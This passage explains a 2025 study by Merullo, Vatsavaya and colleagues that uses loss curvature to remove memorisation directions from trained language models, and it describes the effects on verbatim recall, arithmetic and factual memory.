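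In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead edited models that had already been trained. Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends when a weight changes. In the cat model, the whisker weight affects all 100 photographs and has a curvature of 100, while each private weight affects one photograph and has a curvature of 1. Weight directions with low curvature over the whole dataset are therefore likely to matter for only a few examples. Removing these directions from language models greatly reduced word-for-word recitation of memorised passages, and the method didn't need a list of those passages.

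The edited models could still reason logically and answer questions when the text they were given contained the facts, but they became worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts from memory. Worse recall is unsurprising, since facts have to be stored one by one. Arithmetic follows rules, but Merullo and colleagues suggest that language models do it with specialised directions that few other tasks use. If so, low curvature identifies weights with a narrow use, whether they store facts or help with arithmetic.
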